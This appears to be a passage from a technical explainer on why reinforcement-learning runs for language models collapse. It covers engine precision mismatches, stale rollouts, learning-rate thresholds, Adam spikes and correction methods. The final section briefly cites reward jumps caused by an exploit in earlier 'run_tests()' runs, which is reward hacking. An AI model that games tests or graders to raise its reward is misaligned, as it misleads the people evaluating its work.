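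A growing mismatch might be a symptom of collapse rather than its cause. To test this, *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* introduced VeXact, a sampling engine whose token probabilities match FSDP's bit for bit. VeXact uses the same model code as the trainer and *batch-invariant* kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. The paper compared training runs that sampled with VeXact against otherwise identical runs that sampled with vLLM.

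The simplest comparison used REINFORCE with one update per batch and no clipping. With vLLM, a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model improved until about step 280. Its training reward then fell from 0.574 to 0.255, and its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, the reward reached 0.753 and the AIME score reached 0.534. Both runs used the same grader and questions, so a grader flaw alone can't explain why only one collapsed. A smaller model without experts was also more stable with VeXact.

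GRPO is harder to analyze because it usually makes several updates per batch, four in these experiments, and needs each token's old probability to compute $\rho$. The trainer can *recompute* the old probability by running the finished rollout through the training engine, or the sampling engine can *pass through* the probability it recorded:

$$\rho^{\text{recomputed}}=\frac{\pi_\theta^{\text{train}}}{\pi_{\text{old}}^{\text{train}}},\qquad
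\rho^{\text{passed}}=\frac{\pi_\theta^{\text{train}}}{\pi_{\text{old}}^{\text{sample}}}.$$

With VeXact the two formulas are identical, and a 1.7-billion-parameter model held a training reward of about 0.93. With vLLM, both methods failed, in different ways:

| Old probability | Training reward | Other signals |
|---|---|---|
| Recomputed | Fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 over the first 650 steps, partly recovered, then dropped again after step 1,610 and was near zero after step 1,665 | KL between the new and old policies stayed nearly flat for the first 700 steps. The gradient norm spiked later. |
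| Passed through | Fell to about 0.4 without reaching zero | KL rose noticeably. The loss had no comparably large spikes. |

The KL stays flat when the trainer recomputes the old probabilities because the estimate then compares two sets of numbers from the training engine, which leaves out the gap between the engines. Splitting the loss by the sign of the advantage revealed the effect. For tokens that weren't clipped, the researchers calculated $-(\rho-1)A$, which has the same gradient as the usual loss but equals zero when the ratio is 1. With recomputed probabilities, this quantity drifted further from zero for tokens with negative advantages than for those with positive advantages. The error therefore pushed the updates in a consistent direction instead of averaging out.

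Passing the probabilities through puts the correct sampling probability in the denominator, but the gradient is still computed for the training engine's policy, so an update that helps there may not help in the engine that generates the next rollouts. To test this, the team trained on grade-school math problems for ten steps and recalculated the token probabilities of earlier rollouts after the updates. The probabilities of 17.3% of tokens had moved against their advantage, falling when they should have risen or the reverse. None did with VeXact, which is an important control because all tokens share the same weights, so an update could push some the wrong way even without a mismatch. The paper suggests the optimizer was exploiting numerical errors in the training engine, but the test shows only that many updates had the wrong effect.

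These runs show that optimization can fail even when the optimizer metrics look normal. In the REINFORCE runs, the loss and gradient norm showed problems as the reward fell. With GRPO, the reward no longer moved with these metrics, and in the recomputed run it halved while KL stayed flat.

The experiments covered only mathematics. The main comparisons used a single random seed, but the GRPO result held up with two more seeds and with a Llama model.

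### Reweighting tokens and discarding responses

Multiplying each gradient by the exact ratio $k$ corrects the token's probability on average, but a few very large ratios can outweigh the rest of the batch. Yu and colleagues found that ratios above 1 accounted for 99.96% of the variance in $k$ on one trained mixture-of-experts model.

Yao and colleagues proposed *truncated importance sampling*, which replaces $k$ with $\min(k,C)$ for a fixed cap $C$, often 2 or 3. When the trainer recomputes the old probabilities, this correction restores the missing sampling probability, because

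$$k\,\rho^{\text{recomputed}}=\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}^{\text{train}}}{\pi_{\text{old}}^{\text{sample}}}\cdot\frac{\pi_\theta^{\text{train}}}{\pi_{\text{old}}^{\text{train}}}=\rho^{\text{passed}}.$$

*On the Rollout-Training Mismatch in Modern RL Systems*, the workshop version of their report, found that the method also stabilized training when the sampling engine used much lower numerical precision.

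The cap leaves part of the error in place whenever $k$ exceeds $C$. The method also corrects each token taking the text before it as given. If the sampling engine starts too many solutions with a particular phrase, reweighting the later tokens one by one doesn't change how often that opening appears in the data.

*Masking* drops a suspicious token from the update instead of capping its weight. IcePop, for example, drops tokens whose ratio falls outside a fixed interval. The model then learns nothing from these tokens, and the identity above implies that most of them will be tokens to which it assigned low probability.

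Yu and colleagues' own method, calibrated importance sampling, raises the cap for unlikely tokens. It limits $k$ to $1+\lambda(1-p)$, with $\lambda=2.3$ by default. The cap is about 1.23 at $p=0.9$ and 3.07 at $p=0.1$, so both tokens in the earlier example would keep their full weight. The method still discards part of the largest corrections, and it too treats the preceding text as fixed.

To correct for the preceding text as well, the trainer has to multiply the ratios over the whole response. Li and Liu (2025) showed that this removes the bias but that the variance can grow exponentially with length. In practice, teams cap the product or use *sequence rejection*, which discards a response when its total mismatch is too large. Liu and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3.2 uses a version based on the geometric mean of the ratios. Rejection loses everything the model might have learned from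 the discarded responses and skews the remaining data toward responses on which the engines agree.

Yu and colleagues compared these methods by training models on grade-school problems and testing them on five math benchmarks. The table shows average accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation over three seeds.

| Method | Qwen1.5-MoE | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 28.93 | 67.84 |
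| No correction | 30.99 ± 0.22 | 68.26 ± 0.27 |
| Exact token ratio | 32.48 ± 1.21 | 68.72 ± 0.30 |
| Truncated importance sampling | 31.40 ± 2.47 | 69.14 ± 0.30 |
| Token masking (IcePop) | 34.18 ± 0.55 | 68.99 ± 0.51 |
| Masking of whole responses | 31.15 ± 0.67 | 68.68 ± 0.15 |
| FP16 | 31.02 ± 0.39 | 68.53 ± 0.31 |
| Calibrated importance sampling | 34.78 ± 0.25 | 69.88 ± 0.55 |

The new method had the highest average on both models, but several of the differences were small compared with the variation between seeds. Even the uncorrected runs finished above their starting point, so a mismatch doesn't always destroy a run.

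A badly tuned correction for the mismatch between the engines can bring down the reward. Lowering the fixed cap from 2 to 1.13 on Qwen1.5-MoE reduced average accuracy to 8.88%, far below the untrained model's. A cap of 1.13 cuts about as many tokens as calibrated importance sampling does, but the tokens it cuts are unlikely ones. Adding a lower limit to the weights in calibrated importance sampling reduced accuracy to 6.01%. When a run with a correction collapses, the correction may therefore be the cause.

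Studies also disagree about which correction prevents collapse. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that truncated importance sampling only delayed collapse, while masking whole responses kept training stable but slow. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, truncation was the only correction that prevented collapse, and most of the others collapsed worse than the uncorrected run. In the VeXact experiments, truncation combined with sequence rejection came closest to the run without a mismatch. Most teams have no such reference run, so they can't tell whether their thresholds have removed the mismatch or only hidden its symptoms.

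All these corrections optimize the training engine's policy, but people usually run the finished model in a sampling engine. The best weights for one engine may not be the best for the other, a problem Qi and colleagues call the *deployment gap*. In their runs, the most stable correction reached 95% training accuracy and 34% on AIME 2024, compared with 99% and 39% for training in the more precise FP16 format. Some of that difference may instead come from slow learning, because masking whole responses makes updates noisy. *The Mirage of Optimizing Training Policies* (Liang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the real objective should be the sampling engine's policy.

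### Making the engines agree

For mixture-of-experts models, *routing replay* removes one source of disagreement between the engines. The sampling engine records which experts it used for each token, and the training engine uses the same ones. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025) introduced the method and identified routing differences between the engines as the primary source of instability in these models. Replay stabilized training in the paper's experiments.

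Replay does not remove the other rounding differences. On a 30-billion-parameter model, *Relax* (2026) found that replay reduced the difference in log-probabilities between the engines by only about 38%. The reward curve was the same with and without replay, so the mismatch probably did not limit learning in that run. Replay lengthened each training step by 32% in one software system and 1.9% in another.

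*Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) explains why replay, reweighting and clipping can all help. The grader scores a whole response, but GRPO adds up separate terms for its tokens. If a token's probability ratio is $1+x_t$, the ratio for the whole response is

$$\prod_t(1+x_t)\approx1+\sum_t x_t$$

as long as the deviations are small. The sum of token terms is then a good approximation to the objective for the whole response. Large engine differences or large policy changes break the approximation. The paper also found that, once training was stable, the same starting model reached similar performance under different methods.

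Using the same number format in both engines removes another part of the mismatch. LMSYS found that using FP8 for both sampling and training eliminated the inconsistency caused by lowering the precision of only one engine. The engines may still differ in their kernels and in the order in which they add numbers.

The most thorough solution is to make the engines *bitwise identical*, so that every token probability matches. Both engines must use the same model operations, number formats and order of addition. In November 2025, developers of vLLM and the training engine TorchTitan did this for a 1.7-billion-parameter model. KL between the engines was exactly zero, and over 100 steps the model reached a higher reward than with mismatched kernels, but the run was 2.4 times slower.

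Jiang's IsoExec reduced the slowdown to 25% on a 35-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. Both engines follow a shared specification of every choice that affects rounding, and the software checks that they comply. The specification covers different ways of dividing a model across GPUs, but some methods, such as splitting long texts across GPUs, still need work.

Removing the mismatch didn't meaningfully improve the reward in IsoExec's 50-step test. But it had a much larger effect in a run by the company Fireworks, which Jiang also describes. Fireworks trained the model GLM-5.2 with a KL of about 0.013 between the engines. Clipping discarded roughly 45% of the tokens, and the reward collapsed around step 20. With bitwise-identical engines, clipping discarded no tokens and training remained stable.

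If a run collapses with bitwise-identical sampling and training engines, an engineer can rule out a mismatch between them and check whether the run trained on rollouts from older weights, took oversized steps or reinforced an exploit.

### Is higher precision enough?

An option that takes less compute is to replace BF16 with FP16, another 16-bit format. BF16 uses seven bits for the fractional part of a number and FP16 uses ten. The next number above 1 is about 1.0078 in BF16 and 1.00098 in FP16, so FP16's rounding errors are about eight times smaller. But FP16 covers a much narrower range. Its largest number is about 66,000, and very small gradients round to zero. To prevent this rounding to zero, trainers multiply the loss by a large factor before computing the gradients, then divide the gradients by the same factor.

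Qi and colleagues argue that BF16 is the root cause of the mismatch. When they scored the same responses in both engines, using FP16 instead of BF16 reduced the disagreement over whole responses by a factor of about 24. They then built a training set from 1,460 mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved between 20% and 80% of the time. Because the model could already solve each problem some of the time, a sound algorithm should have approached 100% accuracy on this set.

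In BF16, GRPO peaked at 73% in one training framework and 84% in another, then declined. In FP16, even a simple policy gradient with an importance ratio came close to 100%. FP16 also made training more stable for a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model and a 3-billion-parameter model derived from Llama.

The team also varied the precision of each engine separately. When training stayed in BF16, more precise sampling delayed the collapse, and sampling in 32-bit precision (FP32) prevented it. But FP32 sampling was nearly three times slower, whereas using FP16 in both engines caused no slowdown. These comparisons are good evidence that rounding caused the collapses in this setting, because changing the number format was enough to prevent them.

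Zhang and colleagues found a case where using FP16 didn't prevent collapse. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on about 13,000 mathematics problems, with one update per batch. In BF16, the mismatch surged and validation accuracy collapsed at about the same time, around step 300. The FP16 run collapsed in a similar way. Lowering the learning rate partway through training prevented the collapse in both formats and, in BF16, kept the mismatch small.

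They conclude that the mismatch isn't a fixed property of the number format. They hypothesize that noisy updates move the weights into regions where the model amplifies small rounding differences, which makes later updates worse. Qi and colleagues also saw the mismatch grow before their runs collapsed, so that growth is consistent with both accounts.

The studies disagree mostly about whether FP16 is sufficient. It was sufficient in Qi and colleagues' runs but not in Zhang and colleagues', and in Yu and colleagues' comparison it was barely better than no correction. The studies used different models, problems and training settings, so it's unclear which difference explains the conflicting results. Qi and colleagues say that FP16 isn't the best choice everywhere, since very large models may exceed its range.

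Zhang and colleagues' FP16 run may have collapsed because the remaining mismatch was still too large, or because the learning rate was too high even for a run with no mismatch. Repeating the run with VeXact and the original learning rate would help to decide between these explanations. If the reward still collapsed, the mismatch couldn't be the cause.

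## How do learning rate and stale samples produce a rise and then a collapse?

Even if the sampling and training engines would compute bit-for-bit identical results with the same weights, they compute different token probabilities when the sampling engine has older weights. Many training systems save time by sampling with older weights. If the trainer takes large steps on these old rollouts, the reward can climb for dozens or hundreds of updates and then collapse, even though the grader is sound.

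### Why systems train on old rollouts

In a synchronous system, the trainer waits for every rollout in the batch. Rollouts vary greatly in length, so many GPUs sit idle while the longest rollouts finish. *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (Marek and Ryabinin, 2026) notes that in agentic coding, some episodes take minutes and others hours or days. An *asynchronous* system samples and trains at the same time on separate GPUs. *Stable Asynchrony* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that such systems have finished training up to three times faster.

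The trainer gains this speed by training on stale rollouts. A rollout's *staleness* is the number of updates between the weights that produced it and the weights the trainer is now updating. Some systems load new weights into the sampling engine mid-response, so a single rollout comes from several versions of the policy. A synchronous system also trains on stale data if it makes many updates on one large batch.

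Staleness counts updates, but the harm depends on how far the policy has moved. At a constant learning rate $\eta$, the trainer's weights after $k$ updates differ from the sampler's by

$$\theta_t-\theta_{t-k}=\eta\sum_{j=t-k}^{t-1}u_j ,$$

where $u_j$ is the optimizer's step before the learning rate scales it. Most teams use Adam or its variant AdamW, which divides the average gradient for each weight by that gradient's recent typical size. The entries of $u_j$ therefore have a limited size whether the raw gradients are large or small, and the largest possible gap grows in proportion to $k\eta$. Eight updates at a rate of $2\times10^{-7}$ can move the weights about as far as 16 updates at $10^{-7}$. If the updates point in different directions, they partly cancel and the real gap is smaller.

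### A stability boundary and a collapse clock

Song and colleagues varied staleness and learning rate together in ordinary GRPO. They trained Llama-3.2 models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on 7,500 problems from the MATH dataset. The sampling engine received new weights every $S$ updates, and each update used 256 prompts with eight responses per prompt. Only $S$ and the learning rate $\eta$ changed within a model's sweep. The table shows the update at which the reward collapsed, which was the same for both model sizes.

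| Updates between weight copies | $\eta=10^{-6}$ | $\eta=5\times10^{-7}$ | $\eta=2\times10^{-7}$ | $\eta=10^{-7}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $S=8$ | 32 | 64 | Stable | Stable |
| $S=16$ | 32 | 64 | 160 | Stable |
| $S=32$ | 32 | 64 | 160 | 320 |

Every run with $S\eta$ at or below $1.6\times10^{-6}$ stayed stable, and every run with $S\eta$ at or above $3.2\times10^{-6}$ collapsed. Doubling the interval between weight copies therefore roughly halves the largest safe learning rate. Among the runs that collapsed, the time of collapse depended only on the learning rate, and the update number at collapse times $\eta$ was always $3.2\times10^{-5}$.

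The run with $S=16$ and $\eta=2\times10^{-7}$ has $S\eta=3.2\times10^{-6}$, which puts it on the unstable side. Its reward collapsed at update 160, after a total learning rate of $160\times2\times10^{-7}=3.2\times10^{-5}$. Halving the rate to $10^{-7}$ lowers $S\eta$ to $1.6\times10^{-6}$. If the run still collapsed at the same total learning rate, it would do so at update 320, but it passed that point and stayed stable. At $S=32$, the same cut in the learning rate only delayed the collapse from update 160 to update 320. An engineer who lowers the rate and sees the run stay healthy for longer therefore can't yet tell whether it is stable or will just collapse later.

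To look for delayed collapses, the team trained the 3-billion-parameter model at $S=32$ with four lower learning rates, from $5\times10^{-8}$ to $8\times10^{-8}$. All four runs lasted about 1,400 updates without collapsing, more than twice as long as the clock predicted. For this model and setup, the boundary for collapse lies between $S\eta=2.56\times10^{-6}$ and $3.2\times10^{-6}$.

The collapse times match less exactly than the table suggests, because a new version of the policy produces rollouts only once every $S$ updates. With $S=32$, a collapse recorded at update 32 could have begun at any earlier update. Repeats with other random seeds gave the same collapse times, but at the same coarse resolution. The total also differs between setups. Qwen3-8B, trained on another set of math problems at $S=16$, collapsed at updates 64, 128 and 320 for the three higher rates, a total of $6.4\times10^{-5}$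 each time. At a rate of $10^{-7}$, it remained stable for about 800 updates.

### How staleness could feed itself

Song and colleagues propose a feedback loop to explain both patterns:

1. Just after a weight copy, the trainer and the sampler hold the same weights, and staleness adds no error to the gradient.
2. Each update moves the trainer away from the sampler. The possible error grows with the number of updates times $\eta$ until the next copy resets it.
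3. If the error points the way the weights have just moved, the next update moves them further in that direction, which makes the error larger.
4. If the direction persists after the next weight copy, the movement builds up over many copies into a steady drift.
5. The drift carries the weights so far from their starting point that the GRPO objective no longer indicates which updates will raise the reward.

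In this model, the strength of the feedback is proportional to the average staleness times the learning rate, or roughly $S\eta/2$. Gradient noise outweighs the drift when the feedback is weak, but above a threshold the drift sustains itself.

Adam's normalization accounts for the clock. Because Adam limits the size of each step, a steady drift has a top speed, a distance $v$ per unit of total learning rate. If the reward collapses once the weights have drifted a distance $R$, the collapse comes when

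$$\eta\,t_{\text{collapse}}\approx\frac Rv .$$

$S$ helps determine whether a drift can sustain itself, but it doesn't appear in this formula, so it doesn't affect how quickly the weights move once the drift has reached top speed.

The proof covers the size of the staleness error but not its direction. In a simplified form of GRPO with very large groups, dividing by the standard deviation of the scores reinforces a drift on problems that the language model solves less than half the time and opposes it on easier ones. This effect vanishes with groups of two or three. Clipping tends to oppose the drift. The mathematical model also assumes that the drift keeps its direction from one weight copy to the next, and that $R$ and $v$ are similar for different values of $S$. The sweeps don't test these assumptions. Comparing gradients from stale and fresh rollouts at the same weights would test whether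 the error reinforces the drift.

*On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and Lan, 2026) provides some evidence for the loop. Li, Zhou and Lan trained small Qwen3 models on Countdown, a puzzle about reaching a target number with arithmetic, while the sampler kept its initial weights for all 40 updates. Under one correction method, the error in the gradient grew in proportion to how far the trainer's weights had moved. Runs at half the learning rate followed the same curves when plotted against the learning rate times the number of updates. Under another correction method, truncated importance sampling, the 0.6-billion-parameter model's error stayed within the gradient noise.

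These results support the idea that staleness can reinforce movement already under way, and that a suitable correction can interrupt it. But the experiment never updated the sampler's weights and used plain gradient descent, so it can't show whether a drift continues after such an update or whether Adam limits the drift's speed.

### Why the reward can improve first

In the sweep on the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, unstable runs could raise both training and validation reward before losing the gains. Qwen3-8B also improved rapidly before its collapses. The proposed loop takes time to build up, and stale rollouts still show which answers earned reward, so early updates can produce real improvement. A higher learning rate speeds up this early learning, so an unstable setting can look better than a stable one for the first few dozen updates. A rising held-out score shows that the model has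 improved so far, but the run may still be unstable.

Tian, Xie and Wei (2026), in *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, found the same rise and collapse with much older rollouts. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 1,024 updates on each large batch. With the standard clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2, clipping removed more and more tokens from the updates, and accuracy leveled off. With a range of 0 to 5, the model learned quickly at first, then collapsed partway through training.

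The run with standard clipping avoided the collapse, but its average accuracy on five math benchmarks was 41.8%, compared with 47.3% when each batch was used for only four updates. Tian and colleagues then kept the wide range but dropped below-average responses in which any token's probability had fallen to a tiny fraction of its original value. Accuracy rose to 48.0% with no collapse. GRPO can therefore tolerate a staleness of 1,024 in some setups, so the boundary in the Llama sweeps isn't a general limit.

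### When the learning rate alone decides the outcome

Zhang and colleagues made one update per batch of fresh rollouts, so stale samples can't explain why their run at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ collapsed near step 300. At $10^{-7}$, the mismatch between the engines stayed small, and the model's progress surged around step 1,500. Lowering the learning rate therefore did more than stretch the same run over ten times as many steps.

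The faster run collapsed when its learning rate, summed over steps, reached about $3\times10^{-4}$. The slower run's total was only $1.5\times10^{-4}$ at its surge. If collapse also occurs at a fixed total here, the slower run would collapse near step 3,000. Only a run that continued well past that step could show that the lower rate had prevented the collapse rather than just delayed it.

Response length was an earlier warning sign. Around step 110, the 4-billion-parameter model's average response grew from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000. An 8-billion-parameter model showed the same surge around step 90. The team's upper bound on the gradient error grows with the square of response length, so tripling the length raises the bound ninefold.

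The team used the surge to decide when to lower the learning rate. Their schedule halves the rate at the end of each fixed period until it reaches a tenth of its starting value. They recommend a period about 1.8 times as long as the time from the start of training to the surge. For the smaller model, periods of 125 and 204 steps both prevented the collapse, while a period of 250 only delayed it. For the larger model, 160 steps worked best, and with 204 steps its accuracy on AIME 2024 declined.

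An ordinary schedule based on the number of passes through the data would have been a poor substitute. A run on a quarter of the problems collapsed only a little later than the full run, and a run on 2.5% of them still improved for 300 steps. But the factor of 1.8 comes from two models of the same family, and the team tested it on those same models.

The team's analysis also explains why a lower rate can help more than it costs. Let $b$ be the persistent bias in the gradient, $V$ the variance of its noise, and $L$ a limit on how quickly the true gradient changes. One step of plain gradient ascent improves the expected reward by at least

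$$\eta\,\langle\nabla J,\nabla J+b\rangle-\frac{L\eta^2}{2}\big(\|\nabla J+b\|^2+V\big).$$

Cutting $\eta$ by a factor of ten cuts the first term, which contains the useful progress, by a factor of ten and the noise penalty by a factor of a hundred. The bias $b$ is also in the first term, so it shrinks no faster than the progress. If $b$ points against the true gradient and is larger than it, a lower learning rate only slows the decline. Lowering the rate therefore helps more with noisy updates than with a bias in the same direction at every step.

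### Is the mismatch an optimization problem?

From these runs, Zhang and colleagues conclude that training–inference mismatch is an optimization problem rather than a fixed numerical error. Their best evidence is that the learning rate changed the size of the mismatch while the training and inference engines stayed the same. *The Optimal Token Baseline* (2026) also supports this conclusion. It reduces gradient noise by choosing a better baseline, and the KL divergence between the training and sampling policies stayed small.

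But in the VeXact comparison, matching the engines exactly prevented a REINFORCE collapse at the same learning rate, so the learning rate can't have caused that collapse by itself.

Li and colleagues separated the numerical difference from the effect of old weights. If $p_\theta$ is the trainer's current probability for a token, $p_{\text{old}}$ the trainer's probability at the sampler's weights, and $q$ the sampler's probability, then

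$$\log\frac{p_\theta}{q}=\underbrace{\log\frac{p_\theta}{p_{\text{old}}}}_{\text{policy lag}}+\underbrace{\log\frac{p_{\text{old}}}{q}}_{\text{numerical difference}} .$$

With an 8-bit sampler, the numerical difference stayed at about 0.02 per token throughout training. When the sampler used old weights, the policy lag grew by two orders of magnitude. Zhang and colleagues saw the mismatch grow even without stale rollouts, but the two results may not conflict, because their surge came near step 300, while the runs with a constant difference lasted only 40 steps and hadn't collapsed.

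The claim is true in that smaller or less noisy updates can keep the mismatch from growing, but that doesn't mean the engines are harmless.

### How a few tokens can cause a spike

A small share of the tokens in a batch can account for much of its gradient. When the policy samples a token of probability $p$ with advantage $A$, the policy gradient changes the token's *logit*, the raw score from which its probability is computed, in proportion to $A(1-p)$. For the same advantage, the logit of a token with probability 0.01 therefore changes 99 times as much as that of a token with probability 0.99.

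*On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that updates concentrate on rare, low-probability tokens and that excluding these tokens from training hurts performance. However, *Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning* (2025) points out that small numerical differences on rare tokens produce disproportionately large gradient errors.

Importance weights can concentrate the gradient further. The *effective sample size* estimates how many responses really contribute to a weighted average:

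$$\text{ESS}=\frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

With 64 equal weights, the effective sample size is 64. If one response has a weight of 8 and the other 63 have weights of 0.1, the effective sample size falls to $14.3^2/64.63\approx3.2$. The trainer still processes 64 responses, but its gradient is about as noisy as one computed from three equally weighted responses.

Huang and colleagues tracked the effective sample size while training a 7-billion-parameter model on math problems with rollouts up to ten updates old. It fell first, then the KL divergence between the sampling and training policies rose sharply, and training reward and validation accuracy dropped. In a tool-use run with rollouts at most two updates old, the gradient norm spiked briefly before a rapid collapse.

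Trainers often cap the gradient norm, but this scales down every response's contribution by the same factor. The extreme responses still determine the gradient's direction, while the ordinary ones contribute less than usual.

### How Adam carries a spike forward

Adam keeps two running averages for each weight. With common settings, they are

$$m_t=0.9\,m_{t-1}+0.1\,g_t,\qquad v_t=0.999\,v_{t-1}+0.001\,g_t^2,$$

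where $g_t$ is the current gradient. Apart from small corrections, the weight then moves by $\eta\,m_t/\sqrt{v_t}$.

Suppose a weight's gradients usually have size 1 and random signs. Then $m$ stays near 0, $v$ is about 1, and a typical step is about $0.23\eta$. A single gradient of 100 raises $m$ to about 10 and $v$ to about 11, so the weight moves by $10\eta/\sqrt{11}\approx3\eta$, about 13 times its usual step.

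After the bad batch, $m$ loses only a tenth of its value at each update. If the later gradients average out to zero, the weight keeps moving in the same direction and travels about $30\eta$ in total, mostly within 20 updates. But $v$ needs about 700 updates to lose half of its increase, and until it recovers, ordinary gradients produce smaller steps than before. One spike can therefore cause a short burst of movement followed by a long period of slow learning. Capping the gradient norm reduces the burst if the cap shrinks the extreme gradient.

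Adam's averages can also cause a spike when no batch is unusual, as *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025) showed for supervised training:

1. Gradients become small, and $v$ shrinks slowly.
2. Dividing by a smaller $\sqrt v$ makes the steps larger relative to the gradient.
3. In a direction where the loss has curvature $\lambda$, a gradient step multiplies the distance from the minimum by $1-\eta\lambda$. Once $\lambda$, rescaled to account for Adam's division, exceeds $2/\eta$, each step overshoots by more than the last.
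4. The loss spikes and the gradients grow. This raises $v$, which shrinks the steps and lets the loss fall again.

The paper observed this sequence in a 187-million-parameter language model. Making $v$ adapt faster reduced the number of spikes.

### Does removing the bad tokens prevent the collapse?

*The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) studied spikes in pretraining, where models learn to predict text. Avoiding individual tokens or batches that set off spikes didn't make the model less prone to them, which suggests that a few tokens or one bad batch weren't the whole cause. Adding learnable scaling factors to the model's normalization layers reduced the spikes substantially in five matched pairs of runs.

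In *A Gradient Perspective on RLVR Stability and Winner Advantage Policy Optimization* (2026), tighter clipping removed the most divergent updates, but training still collapsed. Tian and colleagues looked in below-average responses for tokens that the current policy had made extremely unlikely. Masking only those tokens didn't prevent the collapse, but masking the other tokens that came after them did.

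This happens because GRPO computes each token's importance ratio given the text before it. Once the policy has made one token in an old response almost impossible, it would hardly ever write the rest of that response. But the later tokens may have ordinary ratios, so training still uses them at full strength even though they are no longer relevant to the current policy.

Another remedy makes the whole update smaller when a few responses dominate it. Huang and colleagues multiply the learning rate by the square root of the ratio of the effective sample size to its value in on-policy training. If the effective sample size falls to a quarter of that value, the learning rate halves. Combined with a less noisy baseline, this kept training stable with rollouts up to 128 updates old. With rollouts up to ten updates old, the model scored 71.6% on the MATH-500 benchmark, compared with 72.0% for synchronous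 training. Each part of the method improved stability when tested separately, which supports the view that noise helps cause these collapses.

### When does the policy recover?

During pretraining, a model often recovers from a spike because the next batch comes from the same collection of text. *K2-V2* (2025), which describes a language model with a public training record, reports that the run continued after one narrow spike but went back to an earlier version of the model after a cluster of wide ones. It attributes such spikes to aggressive learning rates and to the delay in Adam's averages.

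In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own training data, so a damaged policy makes the next batch worse. If the policy still solves some problems, groups with mixed scores can push it back toward successful answers. If every rollout fails, GRPO gets no reward signal, although a KL penalty may still pull the policy toward the reference model.

Stale rollouts can briefly help a damaged policy, because the sampler keeps the undamaged weights until the next weight copy and still supplies the trainer with useful responses. The policy can also partly recover after the copy. In the VeXact experiments, one GRPO run with mismatched engines regained some reward before falling nearly to zero. The asynchronous sweeps provide no evidence about recovery, because the team stopped each run after identifying a collapse.

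### Why a fix for staleness can fail against numerical mismatch

Marek and Ryabinin found that a method can work for stale weights and still fail for numerical differences between sampler and trainer. Clipping and importance sampling both compare old and new probabilities, but that doesn't mean they will work against every difference between the two systems.

Their analysis starts with the average update for one token, given the text before it. Let $s=\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta$ be the direction that makes a sampled token more likely, $\bar s$ its average over tokens from the sampler $q$, and $A$ the advantage. Then

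$$\mathbb{E}_q[A\,s]=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_q[A]\,\bar s}_{\text{drift}}+\underbrace{\operatorname{Cov}_q(A,s)}_{\text{signal}} .$$

The covariance reflects which tokens led to better results. The other term, which the paper calls *drift*, depends only on the average advantage. Suppose every response earns 1 and the trainer subtracts no baseline. No response is better than another, and $\bar s=0$ if the trainer and sampler have identical policies. If their policies differ, the update still moves the trainer's probabilities toward the sampler's.

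Imitating a fixed sampler would be harmless, because the trainer would eventually match it. But each time the system copies the trainer's weights back to the sampler, the sampler's rounding errors shift the probabilities again, so the trainer's target keeps changing.

GRPO's baseline makes the advantages in a group sum to zero, but the drift remains because a response's expected advantage still depends on what has been written so far. The expected advantage is positive after a good opening, which moves the trainer toward the sampler, and negative after a mistake, which moves the trainer away from it.

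*Score centering* replaces $s$ with $s-\bar s$, which averages to zero over the sampler's tokens and cancels the drift. Calculating $\bar s$ exactly requires the sampler's probability for every token in the vocabulary, so the method stores the probabilities of only the 128 most likely tokens and estimates the rest from the trainer's probabilities. This lengthens a run by less than 1%.

The team tested the method on a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model while lowering the precision of the sampler. With an FP8 sampler, training was stable without correction and reached 58% accuracy on the training problems. At the most severe setting, score centering reached 30%, truncated importance sampling reached 12%, and every other method ended below 5%. The team made the mismatch unusually severe so that failures would appear in short runs. The team expects milder mismatches to cause the same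 problem over longer training, but these experiments don't test that.

In smaller experiments, training with PPO-style clipping did not collapse when the sampler received new weights only every 64 steps, but it did collapse when the sampler used low precision. Clipping limits movement in the direction that the advantage favors, which is how training on old rollouts moves the policy. Rounding errors don't depend on the advantage, and many of them leave the ratio inside the clipping range, where the drift they cause continues at every step.

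Li and colleagues showed that clipping protects against staleness only if the importance ratio measures it. In their PPO runs, the ratio compared the trainer's current policy with its policy just before each batch, so it missed any changes between the last weight copy and that batch. The table gives the 0.6-billion-parameter model's accuracy on Countdown after 40 steps. Accuracy started at 8.2% and reached 46.5% with on-policy training.

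| Correction | Low-precision sampler | Stale sampler |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 0.2% |
| PPO clipping, with the ratio reset before each batch | 26.2% | 0.0% |
| Truncated importance sampling | 43.2% | 20.9% |
| Score centering | 46.5% | 12.2% |
| Importance sampling with score centering | 46.0% | 32.0% |

Score centering removed the effect of low precision but did poorly with old weights, because it still measures the covariance on the sampler's responses, which become less relevant as the trainer moves away from the sampler. *Regularized Score Centering* (2026) adds a KL penalty that keeps the two close.

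Importance sampling corrects for old model weights only while enough responses have substantial importance weights. On a 1.7-billion-parameter model, this correction began to fail at step 11, when the effective sample size fell below half of the batch. Li and colleagues therefore use score centering for the numerical difference and clipping for the policy lag, and copy new model weights to the sampler whenever the effective sample size falls below that threshold. In their runs, the extra copies prevented collapses that clipping alone did not.

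## Can the reward jump upward without an exploit or a real gain in skill?

The reward can rise without an exploit or a real gain in skill if the policy gives its most likely answers more often, the average covers a different mix of rollouts, or the software starts to score or sample differently. An upward jump still suggests either an exploit, as in the `run_tests()` runs, or real learning, as in the surge in Zhang and colleagues' run at a low learning rate. Mismatched engines and stale rollouts usually lower the reward eventually, and when it rises first, the model has often improved for a while.

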